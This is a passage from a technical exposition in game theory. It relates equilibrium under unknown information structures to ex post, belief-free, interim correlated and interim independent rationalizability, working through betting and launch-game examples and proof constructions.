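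A player's beliefs about what the other player thinks possible can also matter. In the game between Rowena and Colin, suppose that Rowena knows which table applies, while Colin has a single type, which is certain of table α even if the table is β. Rowena plays Up in α. Colin works this out and plays Right, since he gives β no probability. When the table is β, Rowena is certain that she faces this Colin, so she plays Down. With no assumption about information, both of her actions survived. Here no extra signal can make Up survive in β, because Colin can't come to think β possible and Rowena can't come to think that he has.

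### The theorem for expansions

Bergemann and Morris prove (Proposition 8) that an action aᵢ is in Bᵢ(tᵢ) exactly when, under some expansion of the original structure, the game has an equilibrium σ in which type tᵢ plays aᵢ after some signal sᵢ in Sᵢ(tᵢ), so that σᵢ(tᵢ, sᵢ) = aᵢ. The deletion procedure therefore gives every action that type tᵢ can play in equilibrium when the players know at least what the original structure specifies.

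The proof is shortest in what economists call the interim form, which specifies the belief of each pair (tᵢ, sᵢ) without describing how the signal led to it. The only condition is that this belief gives positive probability to a combination of a state and the others' types only if tᵢ's belief did.

The same induction as in the proof of the union formula shows that equilibrium actions survive. The only new step is to check that the conjecture of (tᵢ, sᵢ) puts weight only on states and types that tᵢ thought possible, which follows from the condition.

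The converse uses the same construction as that proof. For each action aᵢ in Bᵢ(tᵢ), we create a pair (tᵢ, aᵢ), where the signal aᵢ recommends that action, and give the pair the conjecture that supports aᵢ as its belief. This conjecture is consistent with what tᵢ thought possible, so the pair meets the condition. Again, there is an equilibrium in which players follow their recommendations, and every surviving action is played in it.

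### From beliefs back to signals

In an expansion in the original sense, type tᵢ must also reach each of these beliefs through a signal. The beliefs it might reach, weighted by how likely it thinks each signal is, must therefore average to the belief it started with. Suppose a firm initially gives a good market probability 0.1. The conjecture that supports Launch gives a good market probability 1, the one that supports Pilot gives it probability 1/2, and both give Stock probability 1. Any weighted average of 1 and 1/2 is at least 1/2, so these two beliefs cannot average to 0.1.

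Bergemann and Morris solve this by adding a null signal. A player receives a recommendation only with a small probability ε, split equally among the surviving actions, and otherwise receives the null signal, which makes up the difference. With ε = 0.1, the firm's joint probabilities for the market and its signal are as follows.

| Market | "Launch" | "Pilot" | Null signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
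| Good | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.025 | 0.875 | 0.9 |

After the signal "Launch", the firm is certain that the market is good, and after "Pilot" it thinks the two markets are equally likely. After the null signal, it assigns probability 1/36 to a good market, so it pilots. A small enough ε always exists because there are finitely many supporting conjectures, and they put weight only where the original belief does.

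The formula for φᵢ in the published proof needs a correction. It gives joint probabilities like those in the table, which in each row add up to the original probability of the state, 0.1 or 0.9. But φᵢ is a probability *given* the state and types, so it has to add up to one. Dividing by πᵢ(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ) corrects this. In a good market the firm then receives "Launch" half the time and each of the other two signals a quarter of the time. Bergemann and Morris include this division in their parallel proof for signals that tell a player nothing about the state or the others' types.

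The other detail is what players do at the null signal. The construction gives this signal to everyone or to no one, so a player who receives it is certain that the others have too. The proof lets this player choose any action that is optimal against opponents who received recommendations, but it needs an equilibrium of the game among players who all received the null signal. One always exists if players may randomize, but the paper defines only pure strategies, which assign a definite action to each type and signal. In matching pennies with one type for each player, the players at the null signal have no equilibrium in pure strategies.

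The theorem is still true, and the simplest repair is to let the players randomize at the null signal. The proof also works without randomizing, because players may disagree about how signals arise. We can choose one surviving action for every type and let each player at the null signal believe that everyone else was recommended the action chosen for their type. The player then has a best reply, and this choice doesn't affect anyone else because nobody expects an opponent to have the null signal. In matching pennies, both players at the null signal could expect the other to show Heads. The player who wants to match then shows Heads and the other shows Tails, and each action is a best reply to that player's belief.

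### Dropping the support assumption

Bergemann and Morris observe that the original information structure becomes irrelevant if the analyst still requires every pair (tᵢ, sᵢ) to have a belief and a best reply to it, but no longer requires that belief to be consistent with what tᵢ thought possible. In the launch game, the firm that is certain of a bad market may receive a signal that it had thought impossible. Bayes' rule does not determine the firm's belief after such a signal, so the firm may become certain of a good market and launch.

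Any equilibrium of such an expanded game is an equilibrium under some information structure, so all its actions are ex post rationalizable. Conversely, a player with the expanded type (tᵢ, aᵢ) can hold the conjecture that supports aᵢ, combined with any types for the other players. Every type can therefore take every ex post rationalizable action, whatever its initial beliefs.

### Restricting what players may believe

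Knowing the players' initial beliefs is often not enough to predict their choices. A firm that initially gives a good market probability 0.9 may still receive a bad report and choose to pilot. As long as extra signals are possible, an initial probability of 0.9 allows every choice that 0.01 allows. An analyst with evidence of the firm's belief *when it chooses*, perhaps from its internal forecasts that week, needs a different tool.

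Such an analyst can restrict the players' beliefs directly. For each player i and payoff type θᵢ, the analyst specifies a set Δᵢ(θᵢ) of permitted beliefs about θ₀ and the others' payoff types, and Δ denotes the collection of these sets. The procedure is the same as for ex post rationalizability, except that the part of a conjecture that concerns θ₀ and the others' payoff types must belong to Δᵢ(θᵢ). The actions that survive are called Δ-rationalizable. If Δ permits every belief, they are the ex post rationalizable actions.

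An information structure is consistent with Δ if every type (θᵢ, yᵢ) in it has a first-order belief in Δᵢ(θᵢ). In Ziegler's notation, the set of Δ-rationalizable actions is

ΔRᵢ(θᵢ) = ⋃ { σᵢ(θᵢ, yᵢ) },

where the union runs over all structures Y consistent with Δ, all Bayes-Nash equilibria σ under Y and all signals yᵢ. This is his Corollary 2, which he credits to Battigalli and to Battigalli and Siniscalchi. His own Proposition 2 is the companion formula, which replaces equilibrium with iterated deletion within each consistent structure.

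The earlier proof of the union formula needs only one extra check in each direction. In an equilibrium under a consistent structure, a type's conjecture contains its first-order belief, which satisfies Δ, so the conjecture is allowed in every round. In the converse, the constructed types take their beliefs from supporting conjectures, which also satisfy Δ, so the constructed structure is consistent. The types with signals for deleted actions satisfy Δ too if we assign them the belief of a surviving type with the same payoff type.

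Suppose the internal forecasts show that the firm's probability of a good market is between 0.7 and 1. As before, the first round eliminates Drop and the second eliminates Refuse. In the third round the firm is certain of Stock, so Launch earns at least 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, while Pilot earns 2. This eliminates Pilot, so the analyst can predict a launch without knowing what the forecasts were based on. If the range were 0.6 to 1, both actions would survive, because it would include beliefs on both sides of 2/3.

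A restriction on one player's beliefs can also change what another player does. Suppose Δ requires Colin to give table α a probability of at least 0.6 and leaves Rowena's beliefs free. Colin plays Right, and the Rowena who knows that the table is β plays Down, because *every* type of Colin in a consistent structure favours α and so she is certain that he favours α. Battigalli and Prestipino (2013), in *Transparent Restrictions on Beliefs and Forward-Induction Reasoning in Games with Asymmetric Information*, call such restrictions transparent, meaning that they hold and there is common belief that they hold. In simultaneous-move games, Δ-rationalizability gives exactly the behaviour that is possible if players are rational, their beliefs satisfy Δ and there is common belief in both.

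An analyst may know something about Colin that Rowena doesn't. For such cases, in their work on interactive epistemology, Battigalli and colleagues let the restrictions depend on all of a player's private information, including information that doesn't affect payoffs. For example, one type of Colin could have read a report and give α a probability of at least 0.6, while another type hasn't read it and may believe anything. The Colin who has read the report still plays Right. But Rowena may think she faces the other Colin, so both of her actions survive in table β.

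### Extra signals as a belief restriction

With the same device, the theorem about expansions becomes a special case. Ziegler lets payoffs depend only on θ₀ and the actions. The payoff types then have no effect on payoffs, and Ziegler uses them as labels for the original types. A player with a given label may hold any belief that gives positive probability only to states and labels that the original type thought possible. Δ-rationalizability then coincides with belief-free rationalizability, and Corollary 2 reduces to Bergemann and Morris's Proposition 8. If the player may hold only the original type's belief, the result is interim correlated rationalizability, in which players can still coordinate their actions but learn nothing new about the state.

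The analyst can thus choose how much to assume, from nothing to a complete specification of each type's belief. Economists use this flexibility when they design auctions and other mechanisms. Ollár and Penta (2025), in *Incentive Compatibility and Belief Restrictions*, characterize the mechanisms in which participants are willing to report their information truthfully, for general restrictions on their beliefs. Their framework includes the belief-free and standard Bayesian settings as special cases.

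Battigalli and Siniscalchi point out that some action always survives if Δ restricts only beliefs about the state and payoff types, provided that each payoff type has at least one permitted belief. Their version also lets the analyst restrict beliefs about behaviour, and then the procedure can delete every action. For example, if the analyst assumes that the firm is certain the supplier will choose Refuse, the firm pilots. A supplier who works this out stocks the parts, which leaves the firm with no permitted conjecture. The assumption contradicts common belief in rationality, so no equilibrium satisfies it.

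In games with simultaneous moves, a tighter restriction on beliefs can only shrink the set of predictions, because it leaves fewer conjectures in every round. Battigalli and Catonini (2025), in *Monotonicity and Robust Implementation Under Forward-Induction Reasoning*, report that this can fail when players move in sequence and draw conclusions from each other's earlier moves. A player who sees a surprising move looks for a belief that would make it rational. If a new restriction excludes that belief, the player may interpret the move in a way that was previously ruled out, and respond differently.

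## How does the union relate to interim correlated rationalizability?

At the other extreme, an analyst can assume the whole information structure, including each type's exact probabilities for the states and the other players' types. *Interim correlated rationalizability* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris, 2007) gives a deletion procedure for this case, usually called ICR. "Interim" refers to the moment when players know their own types but not the others', and "correlated" refers to a freedom in the players' conjectures that can have surprising results. The procedure gives exactly the behaviour possible under common belief in rationality and in the information structure.

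### The procedure

ICR deletes actions for each type round by round, as belief-free rationalizability does. Belief-free rationalizability only requires a type's conjecture to stay within what the type thinks possible, while ICR requires it to match the type's own probabilities. For every state θ and types t₋ᵢ, the total weight that a conjecture μ of type tᵢ puts on (t₋ᵢ, θ), summed over the others' actions, must equal πᵢ(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ). Let ICRᵢ(tᵢ) be the set of actions left at the end. Every ICR action is belief-free rationalizable, because every conjecture that ICR allows is also allowed by belief-free rationalizability.

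The conjectures that meet this condition are those of the form

μ(t₋ᵢ, θ, a₋ᵢ) = πᵢ(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ) · σ(a₋ᵢ | t₋ᵢ, θ).

The information structure fixes the first factor. The second is the player's guess about the others' actions, which can depend on the state as well as on their types, even if none of them knows the state.

In the launch game with nobody informed, the firm may expect the supplier to stock parts in a good market and refuse in a bad one, although the supplier can't tell the two apart. Launch then earns 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and Pilot earns 2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2 = 1.5, so Launch is a best reply and survives the first round. If the supplier had to stock with the same probability q in both markets, Launch would earn 1.5q against 1 + q for Pilot and would be eliminated in the first round. The final result is the same in this game, because Drop and then Refuse are eliminated as before, and a firm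 that is certain the supplier will stock chooses Pilot. The procedure ends at Pilot and Stock, which is also the equilibrium.

Two other procedures give the same set. The analyst can delete aᵢ for type tᵢ whenever a single mixed action earns strictly more under every permitted conjecture, or look for the largest self-supporting collection of sets, now with one set for each type.

A third possibility is that a player plans before learning their type. Battigalli and colleagues use the following game to show that this can give a different answer. Ann knows whether the state is α or β, and Bob gives each state probability 1/2. Ann's payoffs are listed first and are the same in both states.

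| Ann's action | α, Left | α, Right | β, Left | β, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 6, 6 | 0, 4 | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Middle | 4, 0 | 4, 4 | 4, 0 | 4, 4 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 6, 4 | 0, 6 | 6, 4 |

Left is a best reply for Bob only if he thinks Ann will probably play Up in α and Down in β. Up is a best reply for Ann if she thinks Right is at most 1/3 likely, and Down is a best reply if she thinks it is at least 2/3 likely. If Ann plans ahead using a single probability for Right, she will never plan to play Up in one state and Down in the other, so Bob would drop Left. ICR lets Ann's two types hold different beliefs about Bob, so every action survives. Battigalli and colleagues prove that the two approaches agree if the conjecture Ann forms in advance may correlate Bob's action with the state. She can then expect Left in α and Right in β.

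### The betting game

Dekel and colleagues use a bet to show how much this correlation can matter. Two players each choose Bet or Not. If both bet, player 2 pays player 1 three units in state θ, and player 1 pays player 2 three units in state θ′. Anyone who chooses Bet also pays a fee of one unit, whether or not the other player bets.

| Player 1's action | θ, Bet | θ, Not | θ′, Bet | θ′, Not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
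| Bet | 2, −4 | −1, 0 | −4, 2 | −1, 0 |
| Not | 0, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

When both players bet, their payoffs add up to −2 in either state, so together they would do better not to bet. Suppose each player has one type and assigns probability p to θ.

Let x be player 1's probability that the state is θ and player 2 bets, and let y be the probability that the state is θ′ and player 2 bets. Player 1's expected payoff is 3x − 3y − 1 from Bet and 0 from Not. The payoff from Bet is highest when player 2 bets only in θ, so that x = p and y = 0. Bet is thus a best reply to some conjecture exactly when 3p − 1 ≥ 0, or p ≥ 1/3. Similarly, Bet is a best reply to some conjecture for player 2 exactly when 3(1 − p) − 1 ≥ 0, or p ≤ 2/3.

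If p is between 1/3 and 2/3, inclusive, Bet survives the first round for both players. So does Not, which is the best reply to an opponent who never bets. The procedure therefore ends with both actions remaining for both players. If p is below 1/3, the first round eliminates Bet for player 1. In the second round, player 2 is certain that player 1 won't bet, so betting would only lose player 2 the fee, and Bet is eliminated for player 2 as well. If p is above 2/3, Bet is eliminated first for player 2 and then for player 1. Betting is thus ICR for both players when p is between 1/3 and 2/3, inclusive, and for neither otherwise.

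At p = 1/2, both players can expect to earn 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 by betting, but each has to believe that the opponent bets in exactly the state where the opponent loses 4. The opponent doesn't know the state, and nothing in the conjecture explains why the opponent's bets would follow the state so closely.

Betting is belief-free rationalizable whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1, a much wider range than under ICR, because player 1 may become certain of θ, player 2 may become certain of θ′, and both may expect the other to bet. If p is 0 or 1, one of the players can't win, and two rounds of elimination remove Bet for both. At p = 0.1, betting is belief-free rationalizable but not ICR, because player 1 would need to give θ a probability of at least 1/3 and ICR fixes that probability at 0.1.

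With a fee of c, the same calculation gives thresholds of c/3 and 1 − c/3, so the range between them covers almost every p from 0 to 1 if c is tiny. Bergemann and Morris state that belief-free rationalizability and ICR give the same answer in a class of trading games that includes this one. That result needs their assumption that the fee is very small. With a fee of 1, it fails at p = 0.1.

### Signals that tell their receiver nothing about the state

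With one type each and p = 1/2, no equilibrium includes betting. If the opponent bets with the same probability in both states, Bet earns −1 on average whether or not the opponent bets. But players who receive extra signals can bet in equilibrium, even if the signals don't change what they think about the state.

Bergemann and Morris call an expansion payoff-irrelevant if, for every player i, the probability of player i's own signal,

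Σ φᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ | t, θ), summed over the others' signals s₋ᵢ,

does not depend on the state or on the others' types. By Bayes' rule, player i then has the same belief about the state and the others' original types after the signal as before it. The signal can still change what player i expects the others' signals to be, and so what player i expects them to do.

Their Proposition 7 is the counterpart of the theorem for expansions. An action aᵢ is in ICRᵢ(tᵢ) exactly when some payoff-irrelevant expansion has an equilibrium in which type tᵢ plays aᵢ after a signal it thinks it might receive.

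The proof that equilibrium actions are ICR uses the familiar induction. The one new step is to show that, because the signal is payoff-irrelevant, the equilibrium conjecture of (tᵢ, sᵢ) assigns probability πᵢ(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ) to each combination of a state θ and the others' types t₋ᵢ, as ICR requires.

For the converse, we again use actions as signals.

1. For each type tᵢ and each action aᵢ in ICRᵢ(tᵢ), choose a permitted conjecture μ that supports aᵢ and puts weight only on surviving actions. Let m be the number of actions in ICRᵢ(tᵢ).
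2. Wherever πᵢ(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ) is positive, set

   φᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | t, θ) = μ(t₋ᵢ, θ, a₋ᵢ) / (m · πᵢ(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ)).

Wherever it is zero, let player i believe that each player's signal is drawn independently and uniformly from the surviving actions of that player's type. Let every type that receives a signal for a surviving action take that action.

Summing the formula over a₋ᵢ gives 1/m, because the weights μ(t₋ᵢ, θ, a₋ᵢ) sum to πᵢ(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ). So each of type tᵢ's m signals has probability 1/m whatever the state and the others' types. The expansion is therefore payoff-irrelevant, and the probabilities sum to one. After signal aᵢ, Bayes' rule gives type tᵢ the belief μ, to which aᵢ is a best reply, so following the signals is an equilibrium.

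The proof for general expansions needed a null signal because the supporting conjectures could disagree about the state but had to average out to the original belief. This proof does not need one, because every supporting conjecture agrees with the original belief about the state, and so does any average of them.

Dekel and colleagues state a version of the result in a remark, with a small error in the direction of a map. Their map takes each original type to a type in a larger structure that plays the desired action. But a map sends each type to only one other type, which can't play several different actions in one equilibrium. The map should instead take each pair (tᵢ, aᵢ) in the larger structure to tᵢ. The proof of their theorem on common belief in rationality constructs these pairs.

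#### The signals b and n

In the betting game at p = 1/2, both actions survive for both players, so each player needs a signal b for Bet and a signal n for Not. The supporting conjectures are as follows.

- Player 1 bets if they expect player 2 to bet in θ and not in θ′.
- Player 2 bets if they expect player 1 to bet in θ′ and not in θ.
- Either player chooses Not if they expect the other to choose Not in both states.

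Putting these into the formula gives each player's opinion of how the signals arise. Each column of probabilities adds up to one.

| Signals (player 1, player 2) | Player 1's opinion, in θ | Player 1's opinion, in θ′ | Player 2's opinion, in θ | Player 2's opinion, in θ′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, b | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| b, n | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| n, b | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| n, n | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

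Player 1 thinks they get signal b with probability one half in each state, so seeing b doesn't change their belief about the state. But after b, player 1 is certain that player 2 also has b if the state is θ and has n if it is θ′. If player 2 bets after b and not after n, Bet earns player 1 an expected 0.5. After n, player 1 is certain that player 2 has n and won't bet, so Not is best. Player 2 reasons the same way with the states exchanged.

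When both players receive b, both bet and each expects to gain 0.5, although one of them will lose 4. This is possible because they disagree about how the signals arise. Player 2 thinks that player 1 receives b only in θ′, while player 1 thinks that signal is equally likely in both states. A common prior would rule out this disagreement, and so there would be no betting in equilibrium.

### The two unions are equal

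An analyst who doesn't know the information structure can apply ICR to every structure and combine the results. If a type is again a pair of a payoff type θᵢ and a signal yᵢ, this gives the union of the sets ICRᵢ(θᵢ, yᵢ) over all structures Y and all signals yᵢ. This union equals the union of equilibrium actions, even though ICR can permit more actions than equilibrium in a given structure. The equality follows from Proposition 7 by a short argument.

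Every equilibrium action under a structure Y is ICR under Y, because we can apply the first half of the proposition with no extra signals. The union of equilibrium actions is therefore contained in the union of ICR sets.

If an action is ICR for some type under Y, then by the second half of the proposition, that type plays it in an equilibrium under some payoff-irrelevant expansion of Y. This expansion is an information structure in which player i's signal is the pair (yᵢ, sᵢ). (A pair that nobody expects, including its receiver, can have the beliefs and action of another pair with the same original type.) The action is therefore already in the union of equilibrium actions.

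Since the union of equilibrium actions is the ex post rationalizable set, we have

Rᵢ*(θᵢ) = ⋃ ICRᵢ(θᵢ, yᵢ) = ⋃ { σᵢ(θᵢ, yᵢ) }.

The first equality is Proposition 1 in Ziegler, who proved it directly and then used the remark by Dekel and colleagues to obtain the equilibrium version.

The equality between equilibrium and ICR holds for the unions over all information structures, but it can fail within a single structure. In the betting game with one type each and p = 1/2, betting is ICR but not an equilibrium action. It becomes an equilibrium action in the structure with signals b and n, where the players have the same beliefs about the state as before. The unions are equal because any action that is ICR but not an equilibrium action in one structure is an equilibrium action in another.

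### Duplicated types

The signals b and n turn player 1's single type into two types. Both give θ probability 1/2, both are certain that player 2 does the same, and so on at every level, so they have the same belief hierarchy. Types that share a belief hierarchy and a payoff type are called redundant. In *On redundant types and Bayesian formulation of incomplete information*, Liu (2009) calls a structure non-redundant if no two types of the same player share a belief hierarchy. Redundant types can differ only in how they connect the state with the other players' types. In *Correlation and common priors in games with incomplete information*, Liu (2015) shows that every information structure can be split in exactly one way into a non-redundant structure and a correlating device that is "individually uninformative", as b and n are.

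Adding redundant types does not affect ICR. Dekel and colleagues prove that two types with the same hierarchy have the same ICR actions in every game, even if they come from different information structures. They prove this by induction, showing that the actions left after k rounds of elimination depend only on the first k levels of beliefs.

1. In round 1, the others may do anything in any state, so only a type's belief about the state matters.
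2. Suppose the claim holds for round k − 1, and take two types of player i that share their first k levels of beliefs. Sort the other players' types into groups that agree on the first k − 1 levels. All types in a group have the same actions still in play, and player i's two types give every combination of a group and a state the same probability.
3. Take a conjecture that supports an action for one of player i's types. Work out how often it has each group choosing each action in each state, and let the other type of player i expect the same frequencies. This gives the other type a permitted conjecture with the same probabilities for states and actions. The expected payoffs are then the same, so the action survives for both types.

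In step 3, the frequencies may differ between states, so the proof depends on letting player i expect the others' actions to vary with the state. Dekel and colleagues compare ICR with interim independent rationalizability, or IIR, which does not allow this. Under IIR, a conjecture must have the form

μ(t₋ᵢ, θ, a₋ᵢ) = πᵢ(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ) · Πⱼ σⱼ(aⱼ | tⱼ),

so that each opponent's action depends only on that opponent's own type. Their first example shows how the results can differ. Player 2 chooses L or R and always earns 0. Player 1 chooses U or D and earns the payoffs below.

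| Player 1's action | θ, L | θ, R | θ′, L | θ′, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 3/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |

Suppose first that each player has one type and gives each state probability 1/2. If player 2 plays L with probability q in both states, player 1's expected payoff from U is q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2. This is less than the 3/5 from D, so D is the only IIR action and the only one that player 1 takes in an equilibrium. Under ICR, player 1 may expect L in θ and R in θ′, which raises the expected payoff from U to 1, so U and D are both ICR.

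Now suppose that each player has two types, with this common prior.

| Player 1's type | θ, t₂′ | θ, t₂″ | θ′, t₂′ | θ′, t₂″ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁′ | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| t₁″ | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

Every type still gives each state probability 1/2, and this is still common belief. But type t₁′ now gives probability 1/3 to "θ and t₂′" and 1/3 to "θ′ and t₂″". If t₂′ plays L and t₂″ plays R, U earns t₁′ 2/3, which is more than 3/5, so U is IIR for t₁′. Swapping the actions of player 2's types shows that U is also IIR for t₁″. Since player 2 is always indifferent, there is an equilibrium in which t₂′ plays L, t₂″ plays R, t₁′ plays U and t₁″ plays D. Both IIR and equilibrium now allow U, although nobody's beliefs about the state, or about anyone's beliefs about the state, have changed.

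In terms of the structure with one type each, t₁′ faces a player 2 who plays L with probability 2/3 in θ and 1/3 in θ′. ICR allows a conjecture like this without the extra types, while IIR allows it only if the information structure contains types that produce the pattern.

The same thing happens in the betting game. Battigalli and colleagues, who multiply all the payoffs by four, give each player two types that match in θ and differ in θ′, with each possible combination equally likely. Player 1's first type can now believe that only player 2's first type bets. Player 2 would then be betting only in θ, so betting is a best reply for player 1's first type. Player 2 wants player 1 to bet only in θ′, so the best replies form a cycle, as in matching pennies. Betting is therefore IIR in this structure, though it isn't when each player has only one type.

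When each player has one type, the predictions for the betting game depend on the solution concept and on p. The table gives the surviving actions, which are the same for both players.

| Probability p of θ | IIR | ICR | Belief-free rationalizable | Ex post rationalizable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not | Not | Not | Bet, Not |
| 0.1 | Not | Not | Bet, Not | Bet, Not |
| 0.5 | Not | Bet, Not | Bet, Not | Bet, Not |

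Under IIR, neither player can bet at any value of p. If player 2 bets with probability q, player 1 earns q(6p − 3) − 1 from Bet, which can reach zero only if p is at least 2/3. Player 2 can break even only if p is at most 1/3. So at least one player rules out Bet in the first round, and the other does so by the second.

### Hierarchies of conditional beliefs

If IIR depends on more than the usual belief hierarchy, what else must a description of a type include? Ely and Pęski (2006), in *Hierarchies of belief and interim rationalizability*, answer this for two players. They start from a game in which each player chooses a, b or a safe action c that pays 0. In one state, each player earns 1 if both choose a or both choose b. In the other state, each earns 1 if one chooses a and the other b. In every other case, a player who chose a or b loses 10.

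Suppose that the states are equally likely and each player has one type. Then a and b each earn at most −4.5 on average against an opponent whose action doesn't depend on the state, so both players choose c. Ely and Pęski instead give each player the type +1 or −1 independently with equal probability, and let the product of the two types determine the state. Neither player learns anything about the state from their own type. But if +1 plays a and −1 plays b, their actions match when their types match and differ when they don't, so each player earns 1 in both states, and this is an equilibrium. Under ICR, a and b survive for every type in every structure, since a player may always believe that the opponent will coordinate perfectly.

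The two types together reveal the state, but the usual belief hierarchy doesn't record this. Ely and Pęski therefore ask what a player would believe about the state after learning the opponent's type. Before learning it, the player has a probability distribution over these conditional beliefs, which is the first level of what they call a Δ-hierarchy. (This Δ is unrelated to the Δ in Δ-rationalizability.) The second level is a joint belief about the player's own conditional belief and the opponent's first level, and higher levels are built the same way.

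In Dekel and colleagues' example, a player with only one possible opponent type learns nothing from the opponent's type, so at the first level of the Δ-hierarchy the player is certain that the conditional belief in θ would be 1/2. Type t₁′ would give θ probability 2/3 after learning that player 2 is t₂′ and 1/3 after learning that player 2 is t₂″, and considers these two opponent types equally likely. Type t₁″ also expects a conditional belief of 2/3 or 1/3 with equal probability. The duplicated types therefore share a Δ-hierarchy with each other but not with the single type, which fits the IIR sets found above.

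Ely and Pęski prove in general that two types have the same IIR actions in every two-player game exactly when they have the same Δ-hierarchy. If their Δ-hierarchies differ, they have different IIR actions in some finite game.

ICR and IIR coincide in many cases. They coincide when there are two players and the state consists only of their payoff types, as in Ann and Bob's game, because a player who knew the opponent's type would know the state, so the state could not be correlated with the opponent's action given that type. An earlier draft of *Interim Correlated Rationalizability* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris, 2006) adds games with strategic complementarities, where each player wants to do more when the others do more. The concepts also agree whenever ICR leaves one action for each type, since every IIR action is ICR and IIR always leaves at least one.

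### Should players expect the others' actions to follow the state?

The betting example can make ICR look too permissive, because it is hard to see why player 1 should expect player 2 to bet in θ and not in θ′ if player 2 knows nothing about the state. Anything that links player 2's bet to the state, such as a rumour player 2 has heard, could be included in player 2's type, and the analyst could then judge whether it is plausible.

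*Interim partially correlated rationalizability* (Tang, 2010) develops this objection as a dispute about method. In Harsanyi's approach, as Tang describes it, players assign probabilities to the state and the others' types, and actions depend on types. In the approach Tang attributes to Aumann, players assign probabilities to everything they don't know, including the others' actions. ICR implicitly follows Aumann, while applied work almost always follows Harsanyi. Tang's alternative lets a player expect the others' actions to be correlated with each other, given their types, but not directly with the state. Its predictions depend on Δ-hierarchies, a result that extends Ely and Pęski's to more than two players. An analyst who follows Harsanyi therefore has to include more in a type than beliefs about the state and beliefs about those beliefs.

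Dekel and colleagues have two replies. One is that a conjecture describes a player's uncertainty, not a mechanism in the world. Game theorists already accept this for games with three or more players. Player 3 may think that players 1 and 2 tend to make similar choices without supposing that they communicate, because the same unknown factor may influence what player 3 expects of both. Dekel and colleagues treat nature as one more player. If player 1 doesn't know what determines player 2's choice between two reasonable actions, player 1 need not treat that choice as independent of the state. They would rather include such correlation in the solution concept than require the analyst to model every possible source of it.

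Their other reply concerns compromises like Tang's, which allow correlation between opponents but not with the state. In the betting game at p = 1/2, this kind of compromise excludes betting because there is only one opponent. Suppose we add a third player who knows the state, always earns the same payoff and has no effect on anyone else's. Player 1 may now expect player 2's action to be correlated with player 3's, and player 3's action to depend on the state. Player 2 can reason in the same way, so betting becomes possible for both. Adding a player with no stake in the game thus changes the prediction, and an analyst using the compromise would need a complete list of everyone who might know something, including people whose actions don't matter. ICR gives {Bet, Not} and IIR gives Not, with or without the third player.

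The spectator example is a good argument against the compromise, but it doesn't count against IIR. IIR's drawback is that the analyst has to know which correlating signals the players might have seen, even if the signals reveal nothing about the state to any one of them. An analyst who doesn't know this, but is sure of the belief hierarchies, has a good reason to use ICR.

The independence that IIR requires is hard to formulate in some models. Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues (2025) extend ICR to games with a continuum of players in *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games*. Economists use such games to model events like currency attacks. Their model specifies how actions and beliefs are distributed in the population but not who holds which belief, and they consider a conditional independence requirement less natural there.

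The dispute does not affect the union over all information structures. Every equilibrium action is IIR, because in equilibrium each player's action depends only on that player's type, and every IIR action is ICR. The union of IIR sets therefore lies between the union of equilibrium actions and the union of ICR sets. Both of those equal the ex post rationalizable set, so the union of IIR sets does too.

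## Must the players be in equilibrium for the formula to hold?

The union formula collects equilibrium actions, and equilibrium is a strong assumption. Every player must be right about what each type of every other player would do, and the definition doesn't explain how they come to be right. The usual explanation is that player 1 plays his part because he expects player 2 to play hers, and she reasons the same way about him. Aumann wrote in 1987 that this would sound to many people "like a plain old circular argument".

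The formula does not require the players to be in equilibrium. If we assume only that they have common belief in rationality, the actions they can take are exactly those on the analyst's lists. The argument is easiest to follow in games whose payoffs everyone knows, the case that *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) studies.

### Signals that have nothing to do with payoffs

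Players who know all the payoffs can still be unsure what the others will do. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, let them base their choices on events outside the game. Forges and Ray (2024), in a review with the same title, recall that Aumann was mainly interested in events whose probabilities people may disagree about, such as horse races and elections. Economists now mostly remember the special case in which everyone agrees on the probabilities.

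In Brandenburger and Dekel's version, there is a finite set of outside states that don't affect payoffs. Each player has a prior over these states and receives a signal that narrows them down. A strategy assigns an action to each signal. In a subjective correlated equilibrium, each player's strategy maximizes expected payoff under that player's own prior, calculated before any signal arrives.

This definition does not restrict what players do after signals they thought impossible. Brandenburger and Dekel show the consequence in a small game, where Row's payoff is listed first.

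| Row's action | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| D | 0, 4 | 0, 1 |

U is better for Row whatever Column does. Suppose two horses race before the game. Row sees the result but was certain beforehand that the first horse would win. Column doesn't see the result and gives each horse an even chance. Row plans to play U if the first horse wins and D if the second wins, and Column plays L. Row's plan is optimal under Row's prior, because the second horse wins with probability zero. Column thinks U and D are equally likely, so L has an expected payoff of 2 and R has 1.5. This is a subjective correlated equilibrium, although Column's choice depends on expecting Row to play D half the time, and D is never a best reply.

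Aumann's a posteriori equilibrium removes such cases by requiring a best reply after every signal, even one the player had ruled out. The model must therefore give each player a belief after every signal, including those for which Bayes' rule doesn't define one. Row then plays U whichever horse wins, and Column plays R. Bergemann and Morris's support assumption guards against the same problem.

Brandenburger and Dekel prove (Proposition 2.1) that the actions played in some a posteriori equilibrium are exactly the correlated rationalizable ones, which survive iterated deletion when a player may expect the others' actions to be correlated. The proof works like that of the union formula. The signals are private recommendations from a mediator, who picks a surviving action for each player at random. The players may disagree completely about how the mediator chooses.

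The theorem is the union formula for a game with one state and one payoff type per player. Ex post, belief-free and interim correlated rationalizability coincide in such a game, because players can be uncertain only about each other's actions.

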